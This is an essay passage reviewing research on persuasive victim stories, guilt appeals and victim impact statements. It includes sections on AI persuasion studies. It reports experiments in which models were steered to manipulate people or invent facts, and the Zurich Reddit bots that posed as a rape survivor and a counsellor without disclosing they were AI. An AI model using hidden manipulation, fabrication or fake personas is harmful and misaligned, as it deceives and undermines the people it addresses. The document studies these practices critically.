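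Green and Brock had tried to observe this in their second experiment by asking the 69 students to reread Katie's story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed circled more than ten. But the students did this after they had read the story, and doubting part of a story is different from objecting to a policy. A councillor can believe every word about the girl's death and still think that lighting the junctions would save more lives.

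*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) is a broader test, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. Across nine experiments, stories met less resistance than other kinds of message, with a difference of 0.21. Across 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story also resisted it less, but the correlation was only 0.13. Stories do seem to lower people's resistance, but only a little.

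Listeners' defenses may be stronger at a council meeting. If Moyer-Gusé is right, stories have an advantage partly because their purpose is hidden, and a campaign can't hide much of its purpose when it plays a monologue just before a vote. The speaker asks for a lower limit, and everyone knows which side arranged the performance.

Reduced counterarguing also has a drawback for the persuader. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments in which presenting facts in a story helped persuasion when the facts were weak but hurt it when they were strong. Absorbed listeners find fewer flaws in poor evidence, but they also give good evidence less credit. A campaign with excellent crash data might therefore do better to present it plainly, since the child's voice helps most when the evidence is weak.

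### One child against many

Charities have long believed that one named child raises more money than a statistic about thousands. In the best-known test, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who saw a photograph of one little girl and read about her gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. They gave in a sealed envelope, so the amounts are better evidence of private feeling than a collection in a crowded room would be.

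Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. In that group, donations were $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. In principle, a councillor could teach the same lesson after the monologue by reminding the room that one terrible case can distort judgement, but that would be a very bad time to say so.

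Small and colleagues attribute the difference to sympathy. Yet people who saw the girl didn't report reliably stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings better predicted their donations.

Later research has given the finding only weak support. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 studies in 2016 and found a correlation of just 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. If half of all people help, that means roughly 52.5 per cent help when the victim is identified and 47.5 per cent when the victim is not. The effect was most reliable for a single photographed child who lived in poverty, bore little blame for it and needed money. The girl in the speed-limit monologue matches part of that description, but she asks for a vote rather than money.

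In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the original experiment with about a thousand people and estimated an effect of zero. The margin of error allows for a standardised difference of only about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 in the original. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The donations were imaginary, which could matter because people are more generous with money they don't have. A separate study of 2,003 Americans repeated another well-known experiment, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, and also found that identifying a single victim made no difference to what people were willing to give.

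Imaginary money can't be the whole explanation, however. René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reviewed which findings about charitable giving replicate. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that they concluded the identifiable victim effect had also failed in field experiments. The effect of asking people directly for money, especially face to face, did replicate. That may be partly because refusing someone in person is awkward, in which case the donations show compliance rather than a changed mind.

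So a campaign shouldn't assume that showing a single victim will work. The failed replications don't count against stories in general, because a photograph and a few lines about a girl's situation give readers much less to become absorbed in than the nine-page story about Katie.

### Guilt and blame

An appeal that is socially impossible to rebut also implies or states that refusing would be shameful. Research on guilt is the closest evidence of how this affects beliefs, but most of the messages studied concern personal conduct, such as giving to charity or buying greener products, rather than votes on laws.

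Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed the evidence in 2000 and found that blunter guilt appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded less in the five studies that compared them with gentler ones. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the correlation as −0.26. If half of all people were persuaded, that would be about 37 per cent of those who received the blunt version and 63 per cent of those who received the gentle one. Five studies are not many, but a larger analysis by Monique Turner and Stephen Rains, *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), also found that the amount of guilt an appeal produced didn't predict how well it persuaded. Stronger appeals produced more guilt (a correlation of 0.29) and more anger (0.24).

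Peng and colleagues pooled 26 studies with 7,512 participants. On average, guilt appeals had an effect of 0.19 compared with neutral messages. That figure flatters them a little, because it counts feeling guilty as one of the successes. The effect was 0.14 on attitudes and 0.16 on behaviour. Some kinds of appeal did much better than others:

| Feature of the guilt appeal | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
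|---|---|---|
| Blames the audience for the suffering | 0.08 (12 studies) | 0.36 (14 studies) |
| Tells a story | 0.32 (11 studies) | 0.15 (15 studies) |
| Recommends a way to make amends | 0.22 (23 studies) | −0.20 (3 studies) |

These figures compare studies that also differed in topic, audience and much else, so they only tentatively support advising the volunteer to describe what happened to the girl, ask for the lower limit, and leave out any suggestion that the councillors killed her. When the researchers adjusted for other features of the appeals' content, blame still looked harmful, though the margin of error just included no difference. The advantage of stories disappeared when they adjusted for differences in method. The effects may also fade quickly, since the one study that waited more than a week to measure them found essentially none.

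*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions*, by Xu and Guo, gives a more optimistic estimate for health messages. It pooled eight studies with 2,061 people and found a correlation of 0.49, which is very large for this field. Peng and colleagues object that several of those studies used messages that weren't meant to cause guilt. Their own average for health was about zero, but it came from only two studies, and neither estimate deserves much confidence.

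### Resistance to pressure

One likely reason blame backfires is what psychologists call reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to choose, and the urge to win it back by refusing. *Message effects on psychological reactance* pooled 33 studies published from 2005 to 2024. Controlling language increased reactance (a correlation of 0.20), anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17) compared with gentler language. The negative thoughts matter most here, because they are roughly what a good story is supposed to suppress.

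Shame may provoke more resistance than guilt does. Guilt is usually about something a person did and can put right ("you voted against the limit"), whereas shame is about what kind of person they are ("you are heartless"). Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes an experiment by Turner with two advertisements for sexually transmitted disease testing. The question in the guilt version was what would give your partner a disease, and in the shame version it was who would. Both offered multiple-choice answers, some written to evoke the intended emotion. People resisted the shame version more.

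Appeals to guilt or shame may work least well on people who already feel bad. *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages* (Agrawal and Duhachek, 2010) found that an advertisement that appealed to shame made people who already felt ashamed more inclined to binge drink, and that guilt appeals had the same effect on people who already felt guilty. The researchers attributed this to defensive thinking. A councillor who already feels guilty about the county's road deaths might therefore be less open to an accusation than one who has never thought about them.

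Pressure can also damage trust in whoever applies it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a study in which 250 British viewers watched short videos for children's causes. Those who saw starving children and heard dramatic language became suspicious of the advertisers and doubted their commitment. But the gentler videos showed children beating cancer, so viewers may just have preferred good news.

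A 2026 meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, summarised in the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), found that moral appeals have a small positive effect on behaviour. Pushy language weakened the effect, but the researchers found no condition in which the average effect was negative. *Forced to face the truth*, a review of more than 400 studies by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, reports an average effect of 0.24 but significant backfiring in 12 per cent of studies. The two results are compatible, since an approach can work on average and still backfire in some cases. If the messages had no effect, chance would produce significant backfiring in only two or three studies in a hundred, so most of the 12 per cent is probably real. Reminders of what other people approve of were more likely to backfire than information about consequences, which counts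 against messages that work by threatening disapproval.

Bekkers and colleagues were more pessimistic, at least about charity. Lake reports that they concluded reminding people of their values doesn't reliably make them give more. They also warn that meta-analyses of published studies tend to exaggerate effects, because repeated experiments usually find weaker ones than the originals. That warning applies to nearly every average in the research on stories and guilt.

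### Personal stories in politics

Most of this research doesn't cover subjects on which people have already taken sides. Two projects on political disagreement are closer to the case of a victim who wants a law, and both had encouraging results for personal stories.

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Emily Kubin and colleagues report 15 studies on how people regard their political opponents. The studies used surveys, face-to-face conversations about guns, YouTube comments on videos about abortion, and 137 interview transcripts from Fox News and CNN. People respected opponents more when those opponents based their views on personal experience rather than facts, especially relevant experience of harm, though both liberals and conservatives expected facts to earn them respect. Speakers who described harm seemed more rational because everyone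 understands wanting to avoid it.

This helps explain why people hear out a bereaved parent but not a lobbyist. But the increase was in respect for the speaker, and a senator can respect Manuel Oliver deeply and still vote against the bill. Respect is also different from fear of looking cruel, although either might keep committee members politely silent.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman measured changes in attitude in three field experiments, reported in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020). In these experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, some canvassers used only arguments about immigration. Others used the same arguments, told a story about an immigrant, asked about the voter's own experiences and listened without judging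 the answers. Arguments alone had no measurable effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged stories, voters' attitudes became more favourable by 0.08, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, on transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

An effect of 0.08 is tiny. It would put about 53 in 100 of those voters above the comparison group's average. It still deserves attention because it lasted, on subjects where almost nothing else works. The researchers also measured it later, in surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit. Voters had little reason to please the canvasser by then, so this is good evidence of private persuasion.

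When a voter said something harsh about immigrants in these conversations, the canvasser asked a question and then told a story. The canvasser had agreed in advance not to penalize disagreement. Kubin's conversations about guns also left each side free to answer. A reply-blocking appeal also uses a personal experience of harm, but it keeps the listener from answering.

In later experiments, Kalla and Broockman tried to separate the parts of the conversation and found that hearing about someone else's experience worked most consistently. Voters didn't need to tell a story of their own. Perhaps a one-way story can also persuade, provided it doesn't accuse anyone. Nobody in either project compared a story that welcomed disagreement with the same story told in a way that shamed people for disagreeing.

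### A story that also shames

None of the experiments described here isolates that combination, and if someone has tested it directly, the main reviews of guilt and of stories don't report it separately. Peng and colleagues came closest, but they counted stories and blame separately and didn't report how appeals with both compared with the rest. Researchers could test it well and cheaply by playing the girl's story to some audiences with the line about heartless opponents and to others without it, then asking everyone to vote in secret that day and again a month later.

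The best guess for now is that the monologue's story and its accusation work against each other. The story draws listeners in and makes them a little less likely to object. The accusation reminds them that somebody wants something from them, and some will start thinking of reasons to refuse. They may well keep those reasons to themselves, so their opposition could harden while the hall stays quiet.

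The accusation could still persuade people it isn't aimed at. The research on guilt measures how people react to messages that blame them, but at the council meeting, the monologue accuses a few councillors while a hundred residents watch. A resident who doesn't feel accused has little to resist, and she may come to think worse of the councillor, and so of the councillor's position. The evidence gives little reason to expect the accusation to win over the councillors themselves, and it is more likely to make them afraid to say no.

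## What happens when an AI does the persuading?

In most of the older experiments, people wrote the stories and guilt appeals. In newer, much larger ones, an AI model writes the message or argues with participants. Facts have usually changed opinions more than emotional or moral techniques, and in one set of experiments appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. But nearly all the participants were alone with a screen, so nobody could think them heartless for disagreeing.

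### Nine experiments on manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investing and one on health supplements. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side.

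Those instructions came in two versions. The "explicit steering" version told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. The "non-explicit steering" version gave it the goal without asking for any such technique, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants then rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition anonymously and give part of a small bonus to a campaign group the researchers had made up.

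The published counts show how many of the people who started on the other side ended up on the side that the cards or the model favoured:

| Subject | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investing, talking to the model changed more minds than reading cards did, but telling the model to manipulate people made little difference. The gap between the two kinds of conversation, 46 versus 49 per cent, could easily be chance. Petition signing followed the same pattern, with 34 per cent signing after reading the cards and 39 or 40 per cent after a conversation.

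Health was the exception. There, the model changed more minds when it was instructed to manipulate, and otherwise did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model dull on health. They also point out that the short, invented health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which participants may have liked better than summaries of arguments.

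The researchers had an AI judge search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and maligning outsiders. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent without it, when the model had only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. The researchers' definition of a guilt appeal includes making people feel that they are behaving badly by not doing something, so it would cover a monologue that makes councillors feel heartless for voting no.

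When the model appealed to guilt or fear, participants were less likely to change their beliefs or do what it wanted. This fits the research on human guilt appeals, where blaming the audience worked poorly. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned some other group or cast doubt on other sources of information, which fits the possibility that the monologue's accusation would sway residents it isn't aimed at.

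These links are only correlations, though. A participant's resistance may have led the model to turn to guilt, rather than the reverse. The researchers also tested many pairings of technique and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. The AI judge matched the experts' labels on 95 per cent of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set.

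Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar mismatch among 1,035 people who asked an AI for everyday advice. For some of them, the AI had a hidden aim, such as selling something. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, but the results didn't track how much people's beliefs had changed. Even frequent guilt-tripping in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the user's beliefs changed.

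Two other limits matter more for the speed-limit example. Google DeepMind tested only text, and the model persuaded participants directly instead of making material for someone else to use. But the volunteer wants a script to perform in front of a crowd. A participant whom Gemini made to feel guilty could keep disagreeing without anyone knowing.

One result does hint that people may act without being convinced. Participants in India were more willing than those in Britain and the United States to sign petitions and donate on policy questions, although their beliefs strengthened less. But those figures include people who only read the cards, so the Indian participants may just have been more willing to sign petitions in general.

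### Facts, including false ones

In the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive, telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other approach tested, including storytelling and other psychological techniques. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues in all. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points.

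Two approaches did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, the kind of non-judgemental exchange of experiences that worked for Kalla and Broockman's canvassers. Deep canvassing may have done worse because a chatbot has no experiences to exchange.

The factual approach made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent when given other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it made more false claims but wasn't measurably more persuasive. A model that makes 25 claims in one conversation probably just gets more of them wrong.

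In the speed-limit campaign, somebody should therefore check a fact-filled speech from an assistant before reading it out. But if a crash figure is wrong, the councillor who wants to light the junctions can at least correct it easily, without looking cruel.

In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found much the same during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a conversation with a chatbot shifted Canadian and Polish participants by about 10 points. Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts and evidence about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality, but that in all three countries the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

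Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia also notes. Stories are supposed to work partly because audiences don't notice they are being persuaded, but facts apparently work on people who do notice. That would make facts useful to a campaign that can't hide what it wants.

A speech to a council is closer to a single message than to a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message from an AI moved opinions by about seven points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41 to 52 per cent further. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that written messages from an AI changed attitudes. Their three experiments had 4,829 participants and covered policies including an assault weapons ban, much like the one Joaquin Oliver's parents want.

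Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation over a written message. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. Participants read a generic message, read one that the model had tailored to their background and beliefs, or had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued with them or asked about their own reasons. Opinions mostly moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic message did about as well as the other approaches. The conversations were short, which may explain why they added less persuasive effect than Hackenburg's.

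The two teams agree that tailoring adds little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it added less than half a point. So the volunteer should do nearly as well with one decent speech for the whole room as with speeches the assistant tailors to a profile of each councillor.

Argyle and colleagues also found that people who read a single message about immigration moved towards the other side's view but did not come to see their opponents as more reasonable. In Kubin's studies, people respected speakers more for sharing personal experiences of harm than for presenting facts. A campaign may sometimes have to choose between a message that changes more minds and one that leaves people on better terms.

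### Getting people to act

Most of that research measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured signatures on real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade some people to sign and chatted with others about something non-political. The persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

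The second experiment compared eight approaches, and how well an approach changed opinions didn't reliably predict how many signatures it won. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Stirring up emotion and inviting people to imagine regretting not signing both worked better, but not as well as getting people to plan how they would act (21.2 points). A mixture of everything did best (23.7 points). The differences were modest, and every approach raised signing.

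Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the changes of opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A tearful monologue might therefore bring more supporters to the council meeting without converting any opponents. Signing a petition is also easy, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

### The Reddit bots

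The best-known test outside a survey did use invented victims. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had spent about four months posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling the users. Some of the accounts posed as people with painful or authoritative pasts, including a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to estimate the user's age, gender, location and politics from old posts.

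In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their bots' comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. The comparison isn't fair, because people choose which posts to answer and the bots didn't choose in the same way. The figure also combines comments that used an invented personal history with comments that didn't, so it can't show whether posing as a victim helped.

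The moderators complained to the university. Their rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and they said people came to the forum to talk with other people, not to be experimented on. The researchers answered that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to stop publication. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

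The bots' comments are close to the version of the speed-limit request in which the campaign presents an invented child as real. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. The writing may simply have been good, but the forum's rules also forbid accusing other users of bad faith, and it is hard to ask someone who says he survived rape whether he is a real person.

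### Does an AI label weaken the message?

The Zurich team might have lost little persuasive power by disclosing that it was using AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), 5,198 people watched a video or talked with a chatbot that argued unauthorised immigrants should qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges. The chatbot told some people it was human and others it was an AI. The difference in its effect between the two groups was 0.00 points on a five-point scale straight afterwards and 0.02 points five weeks later.

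In the same experiment, a three-minute video did about as well as the chatbot. In it, a teacher explained that he supported the policy because he had taught excellent students who couldn't afford college. The researchers chose the video because it had worked in earlier research, so it shows what a good personal story can do, not an average one. Still, it persuaded people without accusing anyone, and the effect hadn't disappeared after five weeks.

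*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar result from another experiment on labels, in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether the researchers had described the model as an AI tool or as a human expert.

A label saying which side the model is on may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A note that a campaign commissioned the monologue might therefore make listeners more cautious than a note that an AI wrote it. However, most people at the council meeting would already know that a campaign had commissioned it.

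These experiments put AI labels on arguments, which are no better or worse for coming from a machine. A victim's plea depends much more on who is speaking. Telling the room that the girl never said these words could take away most of her authority, or it could change very little, just as it made little difference when Green and Brock told readers that a story was fiction. Either way, a label doesn't make it much easier to reply, because a councillor who points to it still has to tell the girl's parents, who approved the words, that those words shouldn't count.

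### Simulated victims

No published experiment appears to test whether a simulated victim silences people who disagree. In one of the closest, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written letters about climate change that were presented as coming from the future and drew on family ties. The letters stirred the parents' emotions but did not consistently change their behaviour. However, the imagined writers were not victims of a particular crime or crash, and the parents didn't have to answer them in front of other people.

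The case of Chris Pelkey, whose AI likeness spoke at his killer's sentencing in Arizona, is more dramatic but shows even less about cause and effect. The likeness said that in another life the two men could probably have been friends. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Judge Todd Lang said "I love that AI" and gave the killer a year more than prosecutors had asked for. Nobody knows what the sentence would have been without the video, and its message was forgiving.

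More experiments with private chats wouldn't settle the matter either, because they measure whether people change their beliefs. A councillor who votes for the lower limit without believing in it would count as a failed attempt at persuasion.

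## How have courts dealt with victims' statements that are risky to answer?

Defence lawyers have long faced a version of the councillor's problem. Before an American court sentences someone for a serious crime, the victim, or a dead victim's relatives, can usually give a victim impact statement, which is a letter, speech or video describing what the crime did to them. The defence can dispute the statement, but a lawyer who tells a widow she is exaggerating her grief may well make things worse for the client.

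The US Supreme Court considered this problem twice in four years and gave opposite answers.

### Booth and Payne

In 1983 John Booth and an accomplice robbed and murdered an elderly couple, Irvin and Rose Bronstein, in their Baltimore home. Maryland law required a report on how the crime had affected the family. Booth's lawyers tried to keep the report from the jury. When that failed, they asked the prosecutor to read it aloud instead of calling the relatives, because they feared that live witnesses would inflame the jury even more. The jury sentenced Booth to death.

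In Booth v. Maryland (1987), the Supreme Court threw out that sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the family's grief told jurors little about Booth's blameworthiness, since killers often know nothing about their victims' relatives. He also thought a death sentence should not depend on how well a family could express its loss. The evidence was hard to rebut, too, because a defendant could cross-examine the relatives but could rarely show that they had exaggerated their sleeplessness or depression. Evidence that the victim had been a bad person might lead to a "mini-trial" about the victim's character. Powell briefly mentioned the "strategic risks" of attacking a victim in front of a jury, but he worried more about distracting the jurors.

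Justice Byron White, dissenting, called the rebuttal problem speculative. He wrote that Maryland had not stopped Booth from answering the report, and that Booth had probably been wise not to try. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in another dissent that the law often punishes people for the harm they cause as well as for their intentions. He gave the example of a bank robber who aims at a guard and pulls the trigger. The robber may face execution if the guard dies, but not if the gun misfires.

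By 1991, when the Court heard Payne v. Tennessee, two members of the Booth majority had retired. A jury had convicted Pervis Payne of stabbing to death Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter, Lacie. Charisse's three-year-old son, Nicholas, survived. At sentencing, his grandmother testified that he cried for his mother and sister. Payne's lawyer had to ask for mercy after the prosecutor told jurors that they could do nothing for the dead but could do something for Nicholas, who would one day want to know what kind of justice had been done.

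The court upheld the death sentence by six votes to three and overruled Booth. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that states may treat the harm a murder causes as relevant to its punishment. He also argued that because defendants could present almost anything in their own favour, the prosecution should be able to show who the victim was. Rehnquist accepted that "for tactical reasons it might not be prudent for the defense to rebut" such evidence, but wrote that parties in other cases face a similar dilemma.

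Justice Thurgood Marshall complained in his dissent that only the court's membership had changed since Booth, not the law or the facts. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the victim wasn't on trial, so her good character should carry no more weight than bad character would. He also objected that the evidence encouraged jurors to choose the death penalty out of emotion.

Rehnquist had a point about dilemmas, because judges would lose a lot of good evidence if they excluded everything that is awkward to answer. But his answer doesn't distinguish between two kinds of risk. Disputing a clear fingerprint is risky mainly because the fingerprint is probably right, while disputing a relative's account of her grief is risky even when she is wrong.

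Payne also left two limits in place. A defendant can still get relief if the evidence was so prejudicial that it made the hearing fundamentally unfair. And relatives in a death penalty case still may not give their opinion of the killer or say what the sentence should be, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Bosse v. Oklahoma (2016). A mother can describe her murdered son to the jury, but only the prosecutor can ask for death. This rule separates the suffering from the demand, whereas a reply-blocking appeal combines them. The separation helps the defence, which can contradict a prosecutor without seeming cruel. The ban doesn't cover other criminal cases, where relatives often ask for the longest sentence available.

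### Grief as evidence

The legal scholar Susan Bandes made the best-known case against these statements in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996). She argues that they encourage hatred and a desire for vengeance, and can stop jurors from seeing the defendant as a human being. Jurors may have to listen to an unsympathetic person's life story before deciding whether to sentence him to death, and they may be less willing to listen after hearing from the victim's mother. Bandes doesn't want to remove emotion from sentencing, which she considers neither possible nor desirable.

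Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge who represents crime victims, replied to critics in *In Defense of Victim Impact Statements* (2009). He argued that the statements show the sentencer how much harm the crime did, may help victims recover, show offenders the consequences of their crimes, and make the process fairer by letting everyone involved be heard. On this view, a harsher sentence after a moving statement might just mean that the judge now understands the crime. That is possible, but the same reasoning would justify almost any effect the statements had.

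Judges have mostly allowed victims' statements but limited how families present them. In 2009 the California Supreme Court accepted an eight-minute video of a murdered boy's family trip to Disneyland, calling it an "awkwardly shot 'home movie'", according to Reason's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*. In 2004 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to let jurors see a 27-minute tribute that set some 200 photographs of a murder victim to popular music. Both videos showed real events, but the tribute's makers had arranged its material to make people cry.

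### Do the statements lengthen sentences?

In experiments, victim impact evidence often makes mock jurors more likely to choose a death sentence. James Luginbuhl and Michael Burkhead reported in 1995 that 51 per cent of participants who received such evidence voted for death, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. In *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale* (2011), Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise showed people a video of the sentencing stage of a murder trial, with or without testimony about the victim. Of those who saw the testimony, 62.5 per cent chose death, compared with 17.5 per cent of those who didn't. Those who saw it also felt more sympathy for the victim and the family.

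These effects are much larger than those of most persuasive stories. They also look more like private persuasion than public compliance, because mock jurors don't have to face the relatives afterwards. The emotion in the statement seems to matter too. Narina Nuñez and colleagues found in 2017 that an angry statement made mock jurors more likely to choose death, but a sad one did not.

Evidence from real courts is much weaker. In an experiment published in 1994, Robert Davis and Barbara Smith randomly chose which of 293 victims of robbery, assault and burglary in the Bronx would have impact statements prepared for the court. The statements had no detectable effect on sentences. Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells (2003) studied death penalty cases in South Carolina using interviews with jurors. Victim impact evidence raised jurors' opinion of the victim, a result similar to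 Jordan and Kouchaki's with readers, but the researchers found no significant link between the evidence and the sentence.

Busy officials received the Bronx statements as paperwork, which may explain why the statements had so little effect. The mock trials probably exaggerate the usual effect, because real jurors in murder trials hear days of other evidence and researchers often choose a mock case that could go either way. The trials may still be a fair guide to close cases. None of these studies compared defendants who challenged the relatives with defendants who kept quiet, so they don't show how dangerous a reply is.

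### The Pelkey video

The most important case about a simulated victim began in November 2021 at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, got out of his truck and walked towards Gabriel Horcasitas, who had honked at him. Horcasitas shot him dead. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court set aside the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

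Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had sat through both trials without showing emotion, because relatives must not influence the jury. "We looked forward to [sentencing] because we finally were gonna be able to react," she said in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). Her lawyer had advised her to humanise her brother, but she struggled to write a statement and decided to make a video in which he would appear to speak instead. She wrote the script, and she, her husband and a friend built the video with several AI tools. Wales told Fox 10 Phoenix, in an interview quoted by ABA Journal, that she had her own opinions about forgiveness but was careful not to attribute them to her brother. But she later told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had intended the video to sway the judge.

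WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* reports that the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, learned of the video the night before the hearing and hesitated before deciding that the court should see it. The defence got no notice, according to Balls & Strikes. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people had sent written statements and ten spoke about Pelkey in court on 1 May 2025, with the video shown last.

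The video opened with the figure explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice. But the figure also called the video "a true representation of who [he] was", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal judges' account. The figure then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

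Judge Todd Lang praised the video and said that the forgiveness seemed genuine. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the relatives that in their own speeches they had said how angry they were and demanded the maximum sentence, yet "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". Lang imposed the maximum after adding that he hadn't heard Chris ask for it.

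Lang imposed a sentence of 10.5 years. Early reports implied that prosecutors had asked for 9.5, but the appeal judges said the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. The sentence was the standard term for the offence, and the most Lang could impose because the prosecution had not alleged anything that would justify more.

The plea in the video was, if anything, for mercy, and the judge gave the living relatives the sentence they wanted, so this isn't simply a case of a dead man's plea frightening a judge into severity. Perhaps the video had no effect, and the ten grieving speakers would have led to the same sentence without it. Or forgiveness may have made Pelkey seem so admirable that killing him looked worse. In that case, a forgiving message led to a harsher sentence, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

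The video was hard to answer, although it wasn't a full reply-blocking appeal, since the figure demanded no sentence and accused nobody of heartlessness. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, didn't object in court, but he later said in ABC15's *Defense attorney appeals after AI video used in court sentencing* that using AI to put words in a dead man's mouth "just felt wrong on many levels". Lamm may have been reluctant to attack the video in front of the family, but he may also have been surprised, or pleased to hear the victim forgive his client.

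### The appeal

Lamm filed notice of an appeal within hours. Appeal judges normally expect a party to object at the time. The defense had not objected to the video in court, so the judges reviewed it only for fundamental error, a harder standard for Horcasitas to meet.

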